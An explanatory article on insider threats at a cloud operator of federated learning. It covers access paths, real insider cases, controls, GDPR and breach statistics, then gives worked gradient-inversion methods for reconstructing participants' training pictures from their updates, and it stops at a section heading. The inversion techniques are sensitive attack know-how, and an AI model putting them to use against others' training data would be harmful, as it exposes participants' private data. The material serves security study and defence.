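# Insider attacks at a cloud provider that runs collaborative machine learning

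## How does a cloud platform train one model for several organisations, and what does its operator control?

Collaborative machine learning is a family of methods that let several organisations train one model on data that each holds separately. Usually a central platform collects contributions from the organisations, combines them and returns a shared model. The organisations are the *participants*, and the company that runs the platform and its machines is the *operator*. When the operator is a cloud provider, its staff administer the machines that every contribution passes through. A dishonest staff member might copy the contributions, skew the combined model, or change it before the participants receive it.

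*Blockchain-based Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) uses a group of garment warehouses as an example. Each warehouse receives sealed boxes of shirts, trousers, shoes, jackets or bags. A camera scans the picture printed on each box, and a model sorts the box by its contents. The cameras are too weak to train a model, so a server at each warehouse trains one on that warehouse's own pictures (its *local dataset*). The resulting *local model* may not be accurate enough, because a single warehouse has too few pictures. All the warehouses therefore send their local datasets and local models to a cloud platform, which produces one *aggregated model* and sends it back to every warehouse.

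The warehouses are an invented example, and the paper reports no incident at a cloud provider. But organisations do have a real reason to join such a scheme. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial in which 13 financial institutions jointly trained a model to spot fraud. Swift (2025) reports that this model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. The trial used ten million artificial transactions, and Swift planned to use real ones in the next phase.

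### What training does

A model of this kind is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. VGG-16, an image classifier that Kalapaaking and colleagues use in their experiments, has about 138 million. The input is a picture, represented as a grid of pixel values, and the output is a score for each type of garment. A *loss function* measures how far these scores are from the correct labels, so a lower loss means better sorting.

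Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the *gradient*: a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. It then moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. If G is the model at the start, Dᵢ the local dataset of participant i, F the loss and η (the *learning rate*) the size of the step, one step gives the local model

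Lᵢ = G − η · ∇F(G, Dᵢ)

where ∇F is the gradient. The dataset appears inside the gradient, so different pictures give a different local model. Anyone who holds the local model therefore holds something that depends on the pictures, even if the pictures themselves never left the warehouse.

Training works badly with little data. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, explain that training minimises the loss on the examples at hand, while the participant cares about the loss on future examples. A small dataset is a poor guide to those. Adding other participants' data helps if their data are similar enough, but that assumption is sometimes doubtful. In an example from the same survey, one hospital may treat mostly young patients and another mostly old ones.

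### One round of training

Federated learning lets participants train a model together without handing over their data. The datasets stay where they are, and only the results of local training are sent. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) extends the term to organisations and describes a typical round of training.

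1. The platform chooses the participants for the round. Among millions of phones it takes a sample; among a few organisations it can ask all of them every time.
2. The chosen participants download the current aggregated model, together with a program that tells their machines how to train it.
3. Each participant runs the program on its local dataset and obtains a local model.
4. Each participant sends an *update* to the platform. This is either the local model or the change from the model it downloaded.
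5. A program at the operator, the *aggregator*, averages the updates. The result becomes the aggregated model for the next round.

The rounds repeat until the engineer in charge decides to stop.

The averaging in the last step follows a simple formula. McMahan and colleagues call the method *federated averaging*, and Kalapaaking and colleagues adopt it for the warehouses. Write |Dᵢ| for the number of examples that participant i holds and N for the total over all n participants. The new aggregated model is then

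G(new) = (|D₁|/N) · L₁ + (|D₂|/N) · L₂ + … + (|Dₙ|/N) · Lₙ

The aggregator applies this to each parameter separately. Suppose three warehouses hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 pictures, and after local training one parameter is 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 in their models. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the aggregated value is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. If the aggregator left out the largest warehouse, the value would be 0.35. A warehouse that received 0.35 could not notice the omission without the other warehouses' local models and picture counts, which only the operator has.

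Every round begins with the platform sending all participants the same model, because averaging models parameter by parameter often doesn't work when they started from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two models trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average was bad when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a significantly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Participants therefore depend on the operator for their shared starting point as well as for the result.

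The operator learns nearly the same thing whether a participant sends its local model or only the change, because the operator can subtract the model it sent out from the one that comes back. After one training step, the difference is the gradient times the learning rate, and the learning rate is normally part of the training program that the operator supplied. After several steps, the difference is a sum of such terms, which are harder to separate. McMahan and colleagues use the same algebra to show that averaging the participants' gradients and then taking one step gives exactly the same model as letting each participant take the step and then averaging their models.

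### Uploading the data or only the updates

The warehouses in the original scenario upload their pictures rather than use federated learning. Cloud providers offer both arrangements. In AWS Clean Rooms, Amazon's cloud customers and their partners train a custom model on what AWS (2025) calls "collective datasets". Google Cloud publishes reference designs for building a federated learning platform on its infrastructure, including one for collaboration between organisations.

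The Swift trial uses federated learning. Under the plan described in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024), each bank receives a copy of Swift's model for detecting unusual payments, trains it on its own transactions and sends back only the training results. A central server managed by Swift then combines these results. Without further protection, what the operator handles differs considerably from one arrangement to another.

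| | Participants upload datasets | Participants upload only updates |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sees | All the local datasets, any local models that come with them, and the model at every stage of training | Each participant's update in each round, the number of examples behind it, and the aggregated model after each round |
| The operator computes | The whole training | The average of the updates |
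| The operator sends | The finished model | The current model and the training program in every round, and the finished model at the end |

Federated learning keeps the pictures away from the operator. This is a considerable gain, because someone who copies an update instead of a dataset still has to extract information from it. Kalapaaking and colleagues treat the privacy of the data as ensured once the data stay local. Avent and colleagues are rightly more careful. They point out that basic federated learning has no formal guarantee of privacy, and that one can construct cases in which the previous model and one participant's update together reveal a training example.

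Federated training also lets the operator choose the program and the model that participants run on their private data in every round, and the participants report the results. An operator doesn't have this control when participants upload their data, but it doesn't need to ask them for anything because it holds all the data itself.

According to Avent and colleagues, federated learning between organisations typically involves 2 to 100 participants. The system can address each one by a name or identity, and each may take part in every round. Federated learning on phones can involve up to ten billion devices. The system cannot address these individually, and each will likely take part only once in a given task. In the warehouse case, a person with access to the aggregator would thus know which company sent which update, and could collect a long series of updates from the same company.

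### Three risks in the warehouse case

Kalapaaking and colleagues describe three things that an attacker inside the cloud provider could do to the warehouses.

A dishonest employee can collect a warehouse's sensitive product information from the uploaded datasets and sell it to a competitor. The aggregated model may still be good, and the warehouse may have no sign of the leak.

The attacker can *bias the aggregated model* by producing it without using the local models that the warehouses sent, or by adding a faulty model to the average. In the calculation above, leaving out one warehouse moved a parameter from 0.44 to 0.35. Adding a model with an invented picture count would also shift the parameter, and the attacker could choose the direction.

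An attacker can let the aggregation run correctly, then change part of the resulting model before the cloud sends it to the warehouses. In the usual cloud arrangement, a warehouse cannot check that the model it receives is the one the aggregator computed.

Federated learning addresses only the leaking of uploaded datasets. The operator still runs the aggregator and delivers the model, so the risks of bias and alteration remain. Kalapaaking and colleagues recognise this and propose moving the aggregation into protected processors on several machines that keep a shared blockchain. McMahan and colleagues had already written in 2016 that participants must still place some trust in the server that coordinates the training.

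### Who counts as an insider

Insiders are not limited to a cloud provider's own employees. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff. In the Swift project, Dave and Santhanagopalan name Rhino Health as the supplier of the core federated learning platform and Capgemini as the manager of its implementation. Depending on their access, people from several companies could be insiders on one platform.

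CISA focuses on harm to the insider's own organisation, but an insider at a cloud provider harms the customers first, and then the provider's reputation and contracts. CISA also describes collusion, in which an insider works with somebody outside the organisation. Selling warehouse data to a competitor is an example. The outside partner may even be another participant. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) treats collusion between the cloud server and some of the participants as likely, and designs its system to account for it.

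It makes no difference to the participants whether the attacker is an employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password. Avent and colleagues define the attacker at the server as a person with root access (full administrative control of the machine), whether by design or through a break-in. *Insider* here likewise means a person who misuses legitimate access at the operator, or an outsider who has taken over that access. It does not include careless employees, whom CISA also counts as an insider threat.

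### Honest-but-curious and malicious operators

Research on federated learning usually assumes one of two kinds of attacker at the server. An *honest-but-curious* (or "semi-honest") operator follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A *malicious* operator may depart from the procedure in any way. As Avent and colleagues define them, both can inspect every message that participants send to the server, in all rounds, but only the malicious operator can tamper with the training.

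*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes an honest-but-curious attacker as one who cannot change what the server executes, for instance by writing and deploying new code, but might store all the data that the server receives and analyse them later. An employee who can only read the aggregator's storage fits this description. An engineer who can release a new version of the aggregator does not, and neither does an administrator who can overwrite the file that contains the finished model. Whether the label applies therefore depends mostly on a person's permissions at the provider. The company's good intentions do not guarantee that it applies, because an honest company can employ a malicious engineer.

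*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) lists modifying, replaying and removing messages as methods available to a malicious attacker. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) adds another, in which the server starts a round by sending a participant a model constructed so that the participant's update reveals more private information than an ordinary update would.

In the warehouse example, an insider needs only honest-but-curious access to leak data, although a malicious insider may be able to leak more. Biasing the aggregated model or altering it before delivery requires tampering, which a defence designed against a curious reader may not hinder. Much of the research nevertheless assumes the weaker attacker. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* calls this the common assumption for privacy-preserving services in the cloud, and treats a server that computes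 incorrectly as a separate, stronger threat. Daly and colleagues likewise assume an honest-but-curious server when they state the guarantee of *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined updates. They also report that current federated learning systems offer few ways to verify what the server computes, so participants generally have to take the operator's word that it follows the protocol.

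## What can one employee of a cloud provider reach, and what holds them back?

A cloud provider divides the running of its platform among many jobs, and few employees can reach all of it. What a dishonest employee can do to the participants depends on the access that comes with the job. Titles and permissions vary between providers, but on a platform without special protection the division usually looks something like this:

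| Access path | Jobs that usually carry it | Leaking data | Biasing the aggregated model | Altering it before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Administrators of the host machines, engineers on call for outages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage and backups | Storage, backup and database administrators | Yes | With write access | With write access |
| Encryption keys | Administrators of the key service, security engineers | With access to the encrypted files | With write access to those files | With write access to those files |
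| Aggregator code and releases | Developers, release engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs and support tools | Support staff, monitoring engineers | Yes | If the tool can change a customer's files | If the tool can change a customer's files |
| Physical machine | Data-centre technicians, repair contractors | Yes, from unencrypted disks | Only with special equipment | Only with special equipment |

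The *hypervisor* is the software that lets several customers' virtual machines share one physical machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a person in full control of it can read and write all of the machine's memory, pause a virtual machine, copy its complete state, move it elsewhere and control its disks and network devices. Encrypting the updates on their way to the platform doesn't protect them from this person, because the aggregator has to decrypt them before averaging them. The updates are also small enough to copy easily. At the usual four bytes per parameter, one update for the VGG-16 image classifier takes about 550 megabytes, so the updates of ten warehouses would fit on a cheap memory stick. To alter the model, the administrator could pause the virtual machine after the averaging, overwrite some parameters in memory and let it continue. Finding the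 right place in memory takes skill, but the participants would see nothing unusual.

*Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) is a design for collaborative training on untrusted clouds. It treats anyone with access to the operating system or the hypervisor as a possible attacker.

Storage is an easier target. It holds the uploaded pictures or, under federated learning, the model after each round and any updates the platform keeps. Data may also remain exposed in backups after a participant deletes the original, and a different team often manages those backups. An employee with write access could replace an update before the aggregator reads it, or replace the finished model file.

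Providers normally encrypt stored files, so that a storage administrator sees only scrambled data and a key administrator sees only keys. One employee with both permissions, or two who cooperate, can decrypt the files. The storage system also decrypts files automatically for any program that has the right to read them, so an employee who can log in under the aggregator's identity can read them without a key.

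By changing the aggregator's code, an employee can carry out all three attacks and repeat them in every round. One added line could set a warehouse's picture count to zero, which would remove that warehouse's update from the average. Another could copy each update to a second location. The altered program runs with its normal permissions, so a record of who opened which file would list only the aggregator. The same access path includes the outside libraries that the aggregator uses and the machine that builds it from source code. Under federated learning, it may also include the training program that every participant downloads.

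Logs and support tools get less attention. To find faults, engineers log what a program does, and these logs may contain the data. If the aggregator crashes mid-round, for instance, the automatic copy of its memory (a *crash dump*) can hold several participants' updates. Support staff may also have tools that open customers' accounts or search their databases.

Data centre technicians replace failed disks and memory, so one of them could take a disk out of the building and read any unencrypted data on it. Interfering with a running machine is much harder, and matters mainly where protected hardware already blocks easier attacks.

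### Documented cases

The Opexus case is the closest to the warehouse scenario. Opexus sells software to US federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. It is a specialised host, not a general cloud provider like Amazon or Google, but its customers' data was also on machines that its staff could reach.

Opexus hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in 2023 and 2024, according to a letter from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* (May 2026) describes the evidence from Sohaib's trial. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through a federal agency's public portal, which their employer maintained. Sohaib searched the agency's database and gave him the password in readable form. Someone then used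 it to enter that person's email account.

On 18 February the company discovered Sohaib's earlier felony conviction and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting. They deleted about 96 databases of government information over the next several hours. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court scheduled his sentencing for 9 September, and he faces up to 21 years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Muneeb over the databases and, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, accuse him of stealing tax records, though these charges are only accusations.

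The search for the password was the kind of leak that threatens the warehouses, and it took only an ordinary database query. Deletion is not one of the three risks, but a person who can delete a customer's database can often change it too. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that certain agencies permanently lost all public records requests from 14 to 18 February, which is consistent with the last usable backup dating from the 14th.

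Two other cases resemble the threat but are not known to involve a cloud provider. Maxwell Schultz, a former contractor, broke into an employer's network after losing the job and caused more than $860,000 in losses. Schultz pleaded guilty in November 2025 and received 24 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team in 2024. According to the company's *Incident Report Summary* (2024), the new employee's workstation began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 says it lost no data.

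Nobody in these three cases tampered with a machine-learning model. The cases are evidence of how insiders get access and how employers fail to notice, but we can't use them to estimate how often an operator's staff bias or alter models.

### What the ordinary controls leave open

Cloud providers guard against insider attacks with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. Asad and colleagues call such measures administrative rather than cryptographic. The measures make misuse rarer or easier to detect, but someone who gains control of the hypervisor can still read everything in memory.

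Background checks failed at both Opexus and KnowBe4. The Akhters had pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and to conspiring to hack into the State Department, crimes they committed while working as federal contractors. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider* reports that Opexus's checks did not find this when it hired them. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, according to SC Media, which would have covered the 2015 pleas. KnowBe4's background check failed even though the company also held four video interviews and verified references. No check of this kind can identify a person who has not yet done anything wrong, or who turns dishonest after years in the job.

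*Least privilege* means giving each employee only the permissions that the job requires. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, describes this as almost impossible to do well in rented cloud infrastructure under normal time pressure, because the permissions are so finely divided. Verizon also found that companies' suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. Both findings are about cloud customers, and a large provider probably manages its own staff better. But however carefully the provider grants permissions, somebody must still be able to repair the hypervisor and release the aggregator.

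For those jobs, providers can require a second person to approve each sensitive action. This is probably the most useful ordinary control against a biased aggregator because it stops a lone developer from releasing a changed program, provided the second person reads the change. Providers also tend to keep an emergency procedure that skips approval during outages, and an insider may be able to use it. Two people can also collude, as in the Opexus case, where one brother asked for the password and the other ran the search.

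Access must also end when employment does. Opexus told its employees they were losing their jobs while they could still reach the databases, and has admitted that it handled the dismissals badly. *The Breach That Did Not Need a Hacker*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, blames a breach at the company FinWise on poor removal of departing employees' access. The association warns that one person can have accounts on dozens or hundreds of systems, and that an account left on just one of them may go unnoticed for months or years.

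Some providers show customers a log of when the provider's staff opened their data, and may let customers approve the access beforehand. The log lets a participant ask about access it otherwise wouldn't have known about. But the provider's own tools write the log, and an employee who works beneath those tools, through the hypervisor, may leave no entry. Insiders also try to hide what they did. Prosecutors say that one minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. Schultz used another employee's account, and the investigation turned to that employee.

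A participant can also hold its own encryption key outside the provider and withdraw it if something seems wrong. This protects backups and discarded disks well, and it keeps the key from the operator's key administrators. It protects the aggregator much less, because the aggregator must be able to use the key, or receive decrypted updates, throughout training. Withdrawing the key later does not affect copies that an insider has already made.

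Outside auditors can check whether the provider has these controls and follows them. Opexus had certification under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The chair of the Senate HELP Committee points out in *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on OPEXUS Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* that this certification requires a policy for screening staff. Opexus did screen the brothers. An audit can establish that a screening policy exists and look at a sample of files, but it doesn't check every hire or every query.

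### Contracts and data-protection law

A contract can require all of these controls and make the operator pay when they fail, which is a strong incentive for the company. But to get compensation, a participant must notice the harm and then show that it came from the operator, often with logs that the operator holds. Cloud contracts also commonly cap the provider's liability, and the cap may be far below the value of a trade secret.

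In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties that the parties cannot waive by contract. It distinguishes the *controller*, who decides why and how to process personal data, from the *processor*, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. A bank that sends customer records to a training platform would normally be a controller, and the platform's operator would be a processor.

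Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. Their contract must require the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, commit its staff to confidentiality, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits and inspections. The processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another processor, which matters on a platform that several suppliers run together. Article 32 requires both parties to provide security appropriate to the risk. Its examples include encrypting data, keeping systems confidential and intact, being able to restore data after an incident, and testing regularly. Both parties must also take steps to ensure that people under their authority process personal data only on the controller's instructions.

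An employee who copies a bank's records for a competitor plainly acts outside those instructions. The participant then has a claim that does not depend on the contract it negotiated, and the operator risks a fine. But Article 32 requires "appropriate" security, which leaves the choice of controls largely to the parties, subject to a regulator's later judgement. An operator may comply even though its hypervisor administrators can read the aggregator's memory.

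The GDPR also covers only personal data. Pictures of shirts and shoes on boxes are not personal data, so the warehouses would have to rely on their contract and on trade secret law. Whether the GDPR applies to an update trained on personal data depends on whether someone could, by means reasonably likely to be used, extract information about an identifiable person from it. There may be no claim under Articles 28 and 32 if an insider biases a model without exposing anyone's data, even if the participants lose a great deal.

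### How often insiders cause breaches

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. People inside the victim organisation were involved in 12% of them, down from 18% in the previous edition. That share includes mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for 766 breaches, or about 3.4%, compared with nearly 8% in the 2024 edition.

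Verizon gives convenience as the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, for example when an employee emails company files to a private account to work from home. Financial motives account for 33% and espionage for 4%. Multiplying the shares puts financially motivated misuse, which would include the employee who sells warehouse data, at roughly 1% of all the breaches.

The 1% figure is a share of breaches, not a rate per employee or per provider, so it does not give the chance that a cloud employee will steal a participant's data. It can fall simply because outside attacks have multiplied. Verizon attributes some of the change in misuse to which organisations contributed cases and how well they could detect and report them. Insiders are hard to catch in real time because they mostly use access that their employer gave them.

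The summary edition of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone without authorisation. Leaving a warehouse out of the average, or altering the finished model, discloses no data, so it would count at most as an "incident", and only if somebody noticed it. The breach figures therefore exclude two of the three risks.

Whether the attacker counts as an insider also depends on whose breach it is. Verizon counts hosting providers as "partners" of the victim, so if the warehouse is the victim, a theft by the cloud provider's employee falls under partners rather than insiders. Verizon found breaches by partners to be uncommon. It also found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, but that much broader figure includes flaws in suppliers' software and cases in which outsiders broke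 in through a supplier.

The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 ranking of the top eleven cloud threats measures what security professionals worry about. According to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026), 507 professionals scored 23 issues from 1 to 10 for importance. The ranking has no entry for malicious insiders, and the Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026) notes that concerns about cloud providers themselves rated too low to stay on the list. Scores within the top eleven differed little, from 7.95 for the first issue, poor management of identities and access, to 7.45 for the last. The first issue might also cover a dishonest administrator, since it includes excessive permissions.

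### The case for trusting the operator

Despite these risks, a participant could reasonably decide to trust the cloud provider. The provider's business depends on customers being willing to hand over their data, and one publicised theft by an employee could cost it far more than a warehouse's product list is worth. It is also bound by contracts and regulations, and it can pay for security specialists whom a warehouse could not afford.

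The evidence on breaches supports part of this argument. Verizon attributes many of the cloud-based third-party incidents that made the news in 2025 to insecure logins or excessive permissions, which are usually the customer's responsibility. In one of its datasets, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on rented cloud infrastructure without *multi-factor authentication*, a second proof of identity that protects an account if someone steals its password. Outsiders are involved in 88% of all breaches. If the provider is much better at keeping outsiders out, a participant may be safer overall, even though the provider's staff could also betray it.

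As an invented example, suppose a warehouse that stores its own data has a 5% chance each year of losing it to outsiders. Moving the data to the provider would reduce this to 1% but add a 0.5% chance of theft by the provider's staff. The total risk would then be about 1.5%, so the warehouse would do better to move its data.

This calculation assumes that the data move. Under federated learning they do not, so the 5% remains and the staff's access to the updates is an additional risk. The provider should then be compared with other possible operators of the aggregator. If the warehouses do not use a cloud provider, one of them may have to run the aggregator, and its staff would have a direct commercial interest in the others' updates. A neutral company with good security seems clearly preferable to a competitor's IT department. I think this is a significant advantage, even if the provider's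 employees are no more honest than most people.

Reputation is the weaker part of the argument. It gives the company a reason to behave well, but an employee who sells a dataset keeps the money while the employer bears most of the loss. It also deters only misconduct that people might discover. A customer may eventually learn that a competitor has its product list, but sabotage that makes a model slightly worse is hard to distinguish from the effects of poor data. An insider at the aggregator can also reach the updates of every warehouse, whereas a break-in at one warehouse exposes only that warehouse. Trusting the operator therefore makes most sense when the data are of modest value and users would soon notice a faulty model. It makes less sense for banks whose fraud model decides which payments go through.

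### What a payment-fraud consortium assumes

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such a system by the chip company NVIDIA, the security company DeepTempo, and the banks J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada. The trial used NVIDIA FLARE, which is open-source software for federated learning, to simulate five financial institutions. Each had 200,000 artificial payment records, of which 0.5 to 0.6% were fraudulent. No institution's training data included every type of fraud.

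The models were compared by *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. Models trained by each institution alone averaged 0.643. The federated model reached 0.903 after 20 rounds, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data in one place. The main gain came from types of fraud missing from an institution's own data, so banks have an incentive to accept some risk from a shared platform.

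In the trial, the one server that averaged the updates and all five simulated institutions ran on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, so a single provider held both the aggregator and the datasets. This did no harm because the records were artificial, and in the intended design each bank's data stay on its own premises. J.P. Morgan describes the arrangement as an isolated environment for each bank, so that other participants cannot see its data. This isolation separates the banks from one another, but it does not by itself keep out the staff who administer the cloud.

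The trial also shows how much passes through administrative tools. Administrators used a central dashboard to create credentials for the server and every client and to submit training jobs, which the software sent to all sites automatically. A second server on the same cloud recorded each client's results, including tables showing which frauds the model caught or missed and saved copies of models. With real data, an insider who could read those tables would learn where each bank's fraud detection was weak, without extracting anything from an update.

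Roth and colleagues tested one protection against people who read the updates. Each client added noise during its local training to achieve *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much the result can reveal about any one record. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger privacy. After 100 rounds, the F1 score was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. Apart from a very small allowance for failure, ε = 1 means that including one transaction can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is a weak formal guarantee, though actual attacks may achieve much less. The protection applies to single transactions, so the updates can still reveal a bank's overall pattern of fraud. The training program adds the noise, so an administrator who could change the job might remove it unless the banks checked the code.

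The trial otherwise relied on good behaviour. Roth and colleagues assumed honest participants and did not test the effect of a harmful update. They suggest adding secure aggregation later to address this assumption. That would help against a curious employee of the operator, but it would make a dishonest bank's update harder to spot, and the banks would still have to trust the server to average correctly.

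## What can an insider learn from the models participants send?

If the warehouses upload their datasets, an insider can simply copy the pictures. Under federated learning, the insider sees only the updates. Even the picture count sent with each update gives the insider some idea of how much stock passes through the warehouse.

To recover the pictures themselves, an insider needs *gradient inversion*, the reconstruction of training data from the update computed on it. The attacks below assume an honest-but-curious operator, meaning that the insider reads the updates but changes nothing. Most of these attacks start from the gradient of a single training step, which the insider can work out from the update.

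### Recovering a single picture

The simplest attack works on a *fully connected layer*, in which every output depends on every input. The layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs and each number in z is the output of one *neuron*. W is a table of parameters with one row per neuron, and b holds one more parameter per neuron, called the *bias*.

Let δ be the rate at which the loss rises when one neuron's output goes up. Raising that neuron's bias a little raises its output by the same amount, so the gradient of the bias is δ. Raising the first parameter in its row of W raises the output by x₁ times as much, so the gradient of that parameter is δ · x₁. The same goes for the rest of the row. The gradient of the whole row is therefore δ · x, and

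x = (gradient of the row) / (gradient of the bias)

Suppose a picture has only three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and the bias gradient is 0.1. The update then contains the row (0.02, 0.08, 0.05). Dividing each number by 0.1 recovers the picture, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The insider needs no prior knowledge of the picture, and one neuron with a non-zero bias gradient is enough. *No More Guessing* (2026) traces the observation to work by Phong and colleagues in 2017.

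The division recovers the fully connected layer's input, which is the picture itself only if that layer comes first. Many image classifiers, including VGG-16 from the warehouse experiments, begin with *convolutions*, which slide small filters across the picture, and have fully connected layers only at the end. In these classifiers, the division recovers a list of *features*, the network's internal description of the picture, and the insider needs another method to turn them back into an image.

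### Several pictures in one update

A participant normally averages the gradients from a *batch* of several pictures. If a second picture, (0.6, 0.4, 0.9), has a bias gradient of 0.3, the averaged bias gradient is 0.2 and the averaged row is (0.10, 0.10, 0.16). Dividing the row by the bias gradient now gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), a mix of one quarter of the first picture and three quarters of the second.

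Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, give the general rule. For a batch of B pictures, the division returns

u = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_B x_B, where aᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_B)

Here x₁ to x_B are whole pictures, and δᵢ is the value of δ for picture i. The weights add up to 1, though some can be negative. The insider knows neither the weights nor the pictures. But each neuron mixes the pictures with its own set of weights, so a layer with 1,000 neurons can supply up to 1,000 different mixtures of the same few pictures. Later attacks try to separate the pictures or avoid the mixtures.

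### Searching for pictures that produce the same gradient

The best-known method ignores the algebra and guesses. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace it to Zhu and colleagues in 2019. The insider starts with random noise in place of the picture, runs it through the model and computes the gradient it would have produced. The insider then compares this with the gradient the participant sent, changes the pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this thousands of times. In the version that most later work uses, the search minimises

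1 − cos(∇F(G, x), g) + λ · TV(x)

where g is the observed gradient and x the current guess. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. TV(x) is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, so the last term favours smooth pictures, and λ sets how much it counts.

Reconstructing training pictures from the models participants send is difficult because there are so many unknown values to recover. A batch of 16 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels has 49,152 unknowns, and a single picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and found that larger batches and higher resolution both made the reconstructions worse.

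Repeated labels also make it harder for an insider to reconstruct training pictures. Guo and colleagues compared reconstructions with the originals using *SSIM*, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The score was 0.74 for four small pictures of different kinds of object, but fell to 0.41 when all four were of the same kind, because their gradients were too alike to tell apart. A warehouse's pictures would therefore be harder to reconstruct if it trained on a batch made up mostly of shirts.

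Some attacks search only among pictures that an image generator can produce, which gives much sharper results. Guo and colleagues tested one of these attacks by replacing the real gradient with random noise. As long as the attack had the label, it still produced a plausible picture of the right kind of object. A convincing image therefore doesn't prove that the insider has recovered anything from the participant.

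### Using the zeros in a gradient

Other attacks do use the mixtures. Many networks apply a function called *ReLU* to each neuron's output, which replaces negative values with zero. If ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero for a picture, the neuron doesn't affect the loss for that picture, so δ is zero and the picture isn't in the neuron's mixture. This happens about half the time. If exactly one picture in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that picture unmixed.

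With three pictures, this happens for about three neurons in eight. With 20 pictures it happens for about one in 52,000, so an insider can't rely on it. But the zeros also help the insider indirectly. The gradient of W is the product of two unknown tables, one containing the δ values and the other the pictures. Infinitely many pairs of tables have the same product, but in the right pair about half of the δ values are zero, and a wrong pair almost never has that many zeros.

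The SPEAR attack looked for the right pair by sampling random groups of neurons, which already took too long with 24 pictures. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the sampling with a guided search for the combinations that have the most zeros. The target was a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A batch counted as recovered only if the reconstructions were practically identical to the originals.

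Wider layers leak more because they supply more mixtures. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the attack recovered every batch of 65 pictures, 41% of the batches of 100, and none of the batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150, and its best version recovered 77% of the batches of 210.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports even better recovery with methods borrowed from error-correcting codes. An attacker who only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94 to 100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker recovered the pictures exactly, along with every picture's label, and could check that each recovered picture was genuine. Earlier attacks of this type had recovered only about half of a batch of 100,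 even when the attacker controlled all the parameters.

### Narrowing the search with the mixtures

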